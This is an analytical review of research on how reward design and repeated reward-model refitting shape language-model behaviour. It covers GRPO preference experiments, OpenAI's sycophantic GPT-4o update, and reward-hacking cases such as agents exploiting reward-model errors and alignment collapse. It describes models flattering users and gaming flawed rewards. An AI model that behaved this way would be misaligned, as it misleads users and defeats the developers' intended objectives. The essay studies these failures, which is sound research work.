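Comparing models trained on only two rewards can't distinguish a jump from a steep but gradual change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, also tested rewards in between. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. Each time a question came up in GRPO training, the reward favoured the first group's answer with probability p and the second group's otherwise. They trained a separate model for each of eleven values of p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with no KL penalty, and recorded how often each model sided with the first group.

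The first group's answer earns 2p − 1 more reward on average than the second's, so the two answers tie on every question when p = 0.5. An exact optimizer would always give the second group's answer when p is below 0.5 and the first group's when p is above it. A model that only matched the reward would give the first group's answer on a share p of the questions.

Liu and colleagues measured how far each model went beyond matching, averaged over the eight values of p from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9. An exact optimizer would score 25 percentage points and a matching model 0. After initial training on balanced example answers, GRPO produced an average score of about 9 across three 7–8 billion parameter models and three pairs of groups (the averages and the figure of 25 are this report's calculations). Qwen3-8B-Base stayed close to matching, with scores from 1.1 to 3.4, while the other two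 models scored between 8.4 and 15.2. The models' behaviour thus exaggerated the imbalance in the reward but did not switch all at once.

This is more gradual than one might expect, because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer, which has to switch abruptly on any one question. The overall change was gradual because different questions switched at different values of p, even though they all had their tie at the same value.

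Random draws explain little of this. Each question appeared in 25 wordings in each of three passes through the data, so its favoured answer was drawn 75 times. At p = 0.6, the less favoured group would win most of those draws on only about 4% of questions (calculated for this report). A more likely reason is that training stopped early. The model began with a different leaning on each question, and when the average lead is small, draws for the two groups mostly cancel out, so GRPO's net update is weak. Longer training might have brought the models closer to a jump, but Liu and colleagues did not vary its length. They also changed p in large steps, such as from 0.4 to 0.6, which moves the lead from −0.2 to 0.2.

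They also found that some models that started with a strong preference for one group never returned to an even balance in training that included GRPO, even when the final reward always favoured the other group. GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers, so a policy that nearly always gives the same answer provides little signal and can fail to respond even to a complete reversal of its reward.

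Changing the reward can also change how a trained model behaves even when the best policy stays the same. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that satisfied two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. An answer that satisfies both earns the maximum under either reward, so an exact optimizer would behave identically. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. A difference of 0.5 for half-correct answers is not a small change, but the experiment shows that sensitivity in real training depends on more than ties between the best options.

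### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

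The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the effect.

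OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update. Its usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

The account fits a near-tie between honest and flattering answers, but it fits other explanations equally well. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals, the strength of optimization, or a measure of sycophancy before and after the update. To see why these matter, suppose user ratings score flattery 0.6 higher than honesty, the main signal scores honesty 0.3 higher than flattery, and training uses a weighted average of the two.

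| Weight on user ratings | λ | Rate of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.32 to 0.35 | 100 | From 23% to 82% |
| From 0.32 to 0.35 | 10 | From 47% to 54% |
| From 0.1 to 0.5 | 10 | From 11% to 82% |

Users would see a similar shift from a slight change in reward under strong optimization (the first row) and a drastic change under moderate optimization (the last row). Because OpenAI changed several things at once, even the new reward signal's contribution is uncertain.

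### Changing the agent as well as the reward

The best-known abrupt shifts in this area come from an experiment that kept each reward fixed and varied the agents' abilities. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in traffic control, a simulated response to COVID, an Atari game and blood glucose monitoring. They varied ability mainly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. With four of the nine rewards, they found a phase transition, a level of ability at which behaviour changed qualitatively and performance on the true objective dropped sharply.

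In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars from merging, so highway traffic kept its speed while the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

Stopping the cars always earned the higher reward, but only the larger agents did it. Pan and colleagues therefore showed that behaviour can change abruptly as agents become more capable, not as the reward changes. An agent near the transition might be unusually sensitive to its reward, but testing that would require making small changes to the reward for agents of each size.

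*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write code, using three rules for which tests count towards the reward, and repeats every run with three seeds. One rule counts all the tests. The other two leave out tests above a threshold, which is lower for one rule than the other. Models trained under the strictest rule consistently wrote more programs that exceeded their resource limits. For the larger model, the rate was 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points between seeds. At both sizes, the differences between rules were much larger than those between seeds.

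The share of problems solved at the first attempt varied more between random seeds for the 7-billion-parameter model (by 0.7 to 1 percentage point) than for the larger one (by less than 0.5). The three rules ranked in the same order with every seed, so the effect of the reward is repeatable at both sizes, which Xu's single runs could not establish. But switching between these rules is a large change in reward, so the results don't show how either model would respond to a small one.

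## What happened when reward models were refitted against optimized language models?

Wolf and colleagues, who argued that RLHF is generally not ε-sensitive, also ran a refitting loop. They are right that the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that their loop converges, but the optimal policy's sensitivity is finite with their settings. They trained with a KL coefficient τ of 0.0001, and the exact optimum under that penalty is a softmax policy with λ = 10,000. If no score changes by more than h, this policy therefore moves by at most 5,000h in total variation distance (calculated here).

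An ε of 5,000 is still far too large, because the theorem applies only when ε is below μ/L, which is never more than 1. If two answers are nearly tied, a refit that moves each score by 0.0001 can shift 46% of the probability from one to the other.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which 6,000 steps of PPO may not reach. In the first round, some policies reached a KL divergence of more than 200 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the starting policy. At that distance the KL penalty subtracts only 0.02 from the reward (calculated here), so it can hardly have held the policy back. The length of the run and the learning rate probably mattered more. Nobody has measured how sensitive such a run is to changes in the reward.

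### Four rounds with a fixed judge

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A larger "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, replaced human raters. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers ran almost every set-up with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds that restarted from the base policy, the gold score stayed positive at those distances. The gap between the fitted reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. Gains faded after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

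The results depended on what each round inherited from earlier ones:

- **Data.** Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, did less well.
- **Reward model.** Averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than using the newest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, it came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.
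- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the base policy worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from over-optimization, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues blame the loss of entropy during prolonged training. Starting partway between the previous round's start and its result helped on average but could not rescue the worst seeds.

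These results do not show that the loop converges, because Wolf and colleagues compared each reward model with the gold model, not with the previous reward model. Gains would fade if the loop were converging, but also if it kept moving between equally good policies. Pooling also makes successive reward models more alike, whatever the policy does.

The theorem describes a loop that restarts from the base policy and uses only the newest comparisons and reward model, so the set-up that does this is the most informative for the theory. It had only four seeds, but it also improved greatly on the first round. In the two-answer example at λ = 8, the policy swings almost completely from one answer to the other by the fourth round. A swing that large between good and bad answers would probably have shown up in the gold scores. A slower or smaller swing might not have shown up, and a swing between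 answers that the gold model scores alike would not have.

### Why a loop can settle without the guarantee

Refitting settles more easily than the theorem suggests when the judge's standards are fixed. The sensitivity ε counts every change in the data, including changes in which answers appear. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that changes in which answers appear do not matter by themselves if the model can represent any function and every input keeps a nonzero probability.

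What matters in Hardt's analysis is whether the outcomes respond to the model. Suppose the average outcome for an input is a fixed signal s plus b times the model's current prediction f. Refitting by least squares, with a penalty of weight w on large predictions, replaces f by

(s + bf)/(1 + w).

Refitting converges from every starting point if the absolute value of b is below 1 + w. A fixed gold model has b = 0, so one refit is enough. If raters come to like whatever the reward model scores highly, b is positive. At b = 1.5, refitting diverges without a penalty (w = 0), while a penalty of weight 1 (w = 1) shrinks the error by a quarter each round (calculated here).

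The reward models in the experiment do not meet Hardt's conditions. A model with 70 million parameters cannot represent every judgement, and 1,000 prompts per round leave most possible answers unseen, so the mix of answers used for training still affects the fitted model. This would explain why pooled data helped and suggests that a larger reward model should make refitting more stable.

### Settling on a bad policy

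Repeated refitting can also settle on a bad policy. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) use the term "alignment collapse" for a failure in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and refitting on the resulting data does not remove them.

The proposed explanation is that ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's answers will shape the next reward model. If training accounted for this, the policy's gradient would have a second part, the parameter-steering term. For each answer, this term measures how training the reward model on that answer would change the average score of the policy's answers.

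The two-answer loop shows the effect (worked here). After a policy uses an exploit with frequency q, the refitted reward model gives the exploit a lead of c − kq, so the exploit earns the policy an extra q(c − kq) on average. The slope of this quantity is

(c − kq) − kq.

Ordinary training follows only the bracketed part, and the final −kq is the steering term. With c = 0.5 and k = 1, an argmax policy that ignores the steering term alternates between always and never using the exploit. A policy that includes it settles at q = 0.25, because its objective curves downwards and has a single peak. However, including the steering term does not guarantee safety, because Gauthier and colleagues note that the exact term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them.

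They also prove that, with a linear reward model, ordinary refitting in small steps can converge to an output that is worse than the best available. This report's one-dimensional example uses the settings of their simulation but leaves out a small weight decay. The policy chooses an amount y of some quality, such as reassurance. The true worth of an answer peaks at 10 when y is about 3.5 and falls off on either side. The reward model can only multiply y by a weight, and the policy receives that reward minus a penalty of 0.1y², so it does best by setting y to five times the weight.

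If each round moves the weight slightly towards a better fit, the loop settles where the weight is about 1 and y is about 5. The reward model scores this output at 5, which is its true worth. Refitting doesn't change the model, because this is the only output it is fitted to, even though a smaller y would be worth twice as much. Stronger optimization makes the stable point worse. With a tenth of the penalty, the loop settles at y = 6.4, where the true worth is 0.8.

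The same example fails to settle if each round refits the weight completely. Near the stable point, a full refit reverses the sign of the error and makes it five to six times as large. Starting from y = 5.1, the next three values are 4.4, 8.8 and almost 0. Smaller refits stop the swings here, but the resulting policy is half as good as it could be. Collapse and failure to settle are therefore different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Developers would notice swings by comparing successive rounds, but to detect collapse they would need to check the answers against an independent standard.

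Capacity made a large difference in a simulation with a neural reward model, ten-dimensional outputs and 4,000 rounds. With two hidden layers of 32 units, the policy ended far from the best output, but this collapse largely disappeared with 256 units in each layer. Keeping the full training history also helped substantially, but enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 did not help consistently. The fitting loss was not strongly convex at any of the 81 points in training that Gauthier and colleagues checked, so the convergence theorem would not have applied there for any value of ε.

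The researchers then ran a small experiment with the language model Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt, and training reinforced the answer with the best score. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the preferences for updating the last layer of the reward model. Ordinary training ranked answers by the reward model's score alone, and two alternatives added an approximate steering term. Another language model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

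| Steering term | Wins against ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the frozen model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimated from the reward model's last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version queries the source of the preferences while choosing answers, which ordinary training does not do, so some of its advantage may come from better information rather than from foresight. The second version does not do this, but its lead is small enough that differences between training runs might explain it, since all runs used the same random seed. All the comparisons are between trained policies, so they do not show whether ordinary refitting made the original model worse, or whether any of the loops had settled.

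### Repairing one exploit after another

Developers can also deliberately search for exploits and refit against them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They added about 1,000 comparisons built from these answers to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded. RLHF could then run for three times as many steps as with conventional reward models without reward hacking. Refitting thus made the reward model more robust to optimization, at least against exploits of the kind their search could find.

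Repairs to written grading rubrics have been less successful at ending exploitation. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an adversary attacked each rubric again after a repair and found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. But the exploits became weaker over successive rewrites. Their mean lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the share of these tasks on which the honest answer led rose from 0.1% to 33%.

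A mean lead of 0.01 is close to a tie, and the two-answer loop also ends near a tie under strong optimization. Large leads in opposite directions may cancel out in the mean, and a rubric differs from a refitted reward model. But if many tasks end near a tie, the next small revision would sharply change a strong optimizer's behaviour.

Performance does oscillate in some refitting loops. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an agent meant to water tomatoes in a simple grid world. Its true performance repeatedly fell when new preferences arrived and rose again in later rounds. At one point, the reward model had learned from the comparisons to reward every visit to a square with tomatoes, so the agent stayed at one such square instead of watering all the tomatoes. The paper attributes the instability to the difficulty of learning the right reward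 from these comparisons, so this result is not evidence that a lower λ would have helped.

Other methods correct the reward while the policy is still training. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and the reward model together, and reports less reward hacking than with a fixed reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read the policy's answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, these penalties allowed longer training before quality declined. The method kept its advantage even after they retrained the reward model on the bad habits it had uncovered. Frequent corrections give the policy less time to exploit any one error, much as small refits prevented the swings in the one-dimensional example.

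### Does stronger optimization cause oscillation?

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, varied optimization strength and measured whether repeated rounds of training settled. Their method trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The exact optimum still multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(λ × score). The score is the response's average chance of beating the responses sampled in that round, so it changes with the policy.

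Two more settings matter (the symbols here differ from the paper's). A share ρ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The number κ sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At κ = 0 the reference stays fixed, and at κ = 1 the newest policy replaces it every round.

Their main example has three responses that beat each other in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, each with probability ½ + m. An even split between them is a fixed point. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around it without converging if

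κ² + m²λ²ρ²/3 > 1.

They also prove a convergence condition for any set of preferences, which for this example becomes κ + 0.87mλρ < 1. The table, calculated for this report, applies both conditions to m = 0.25.

| Share from current policy, ρ | Reference tracking, κ | Convergence guaranteed for λ below | Oscillation for λ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 3.0 |
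| 1 | 1 | No guarantee | 0 |

Taking half the responses from a fixed source doubles the largest λ at which the loop remains stable. Letting the reference follow the policy lowers this limit because scores from earlier rounds accumulate. At κ = 1, the loop oscillates at every λ.

When preferences have a consistent order, the policy concentrates instead of oscillating. As λρ/(1 − κ) grows, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the most preferred response, and at κ = 1 it eventually does so for any λ. This outcome is stable, but whether it is good depends on the preferences. It is also consistent with what Wolf and colleagues found when they continued from the last policy and measured the KL penalty from there, which corresponds to κ = 1. Entropy fell, and later rounds could no longer change the policy much.

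Chen and colleagues tested the theory on preferences derived from human ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset. They took four responses to each prompt and ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds. On the 118 prompts with circular preferences, the average size of the oscillations increased with λρ and with κ, although their size varied widely between prompts. On 4,924 prompts with a strong consistent order, the policies became more concentrated.

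This is good evidence that stronger optimization can stop a loop from settling, but only under conditions that may be uncommon. Fewer than 2% of the prompts had circular preferences, even though the experiment made circular preferences more likely by comparing each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness for one pair and verbosity for another. The experiment also applied an exact formula to four responses, so it leaves out everything that makes a real training run differ from the optimum.

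No study described here does the same with a trained language model and a refitted reward model. Wolf and colleagues kept τ at 0.0001 in every round, so their results don't show whether a loop with weaker optimization would settle sooner. The gold scores they recorded throughout each training run show only how quality changes as optimization proceeds.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two methods. One divided the KL coefficient by i in iteration i and kept the reference policy fixed. The other kept the coefficient constant and reset the reference to the newest policy. At the exact optimum, both methods give the same policy, because resetting the reference i − 1 times also multiplies λ by i. In practice, resetting achieved better gold scores, so at least one of the methods must have stopped short of the optimum.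 Since τ alone does not determine how much the trained policy responds to each refit, an experiment on convergence would have to measure that response.
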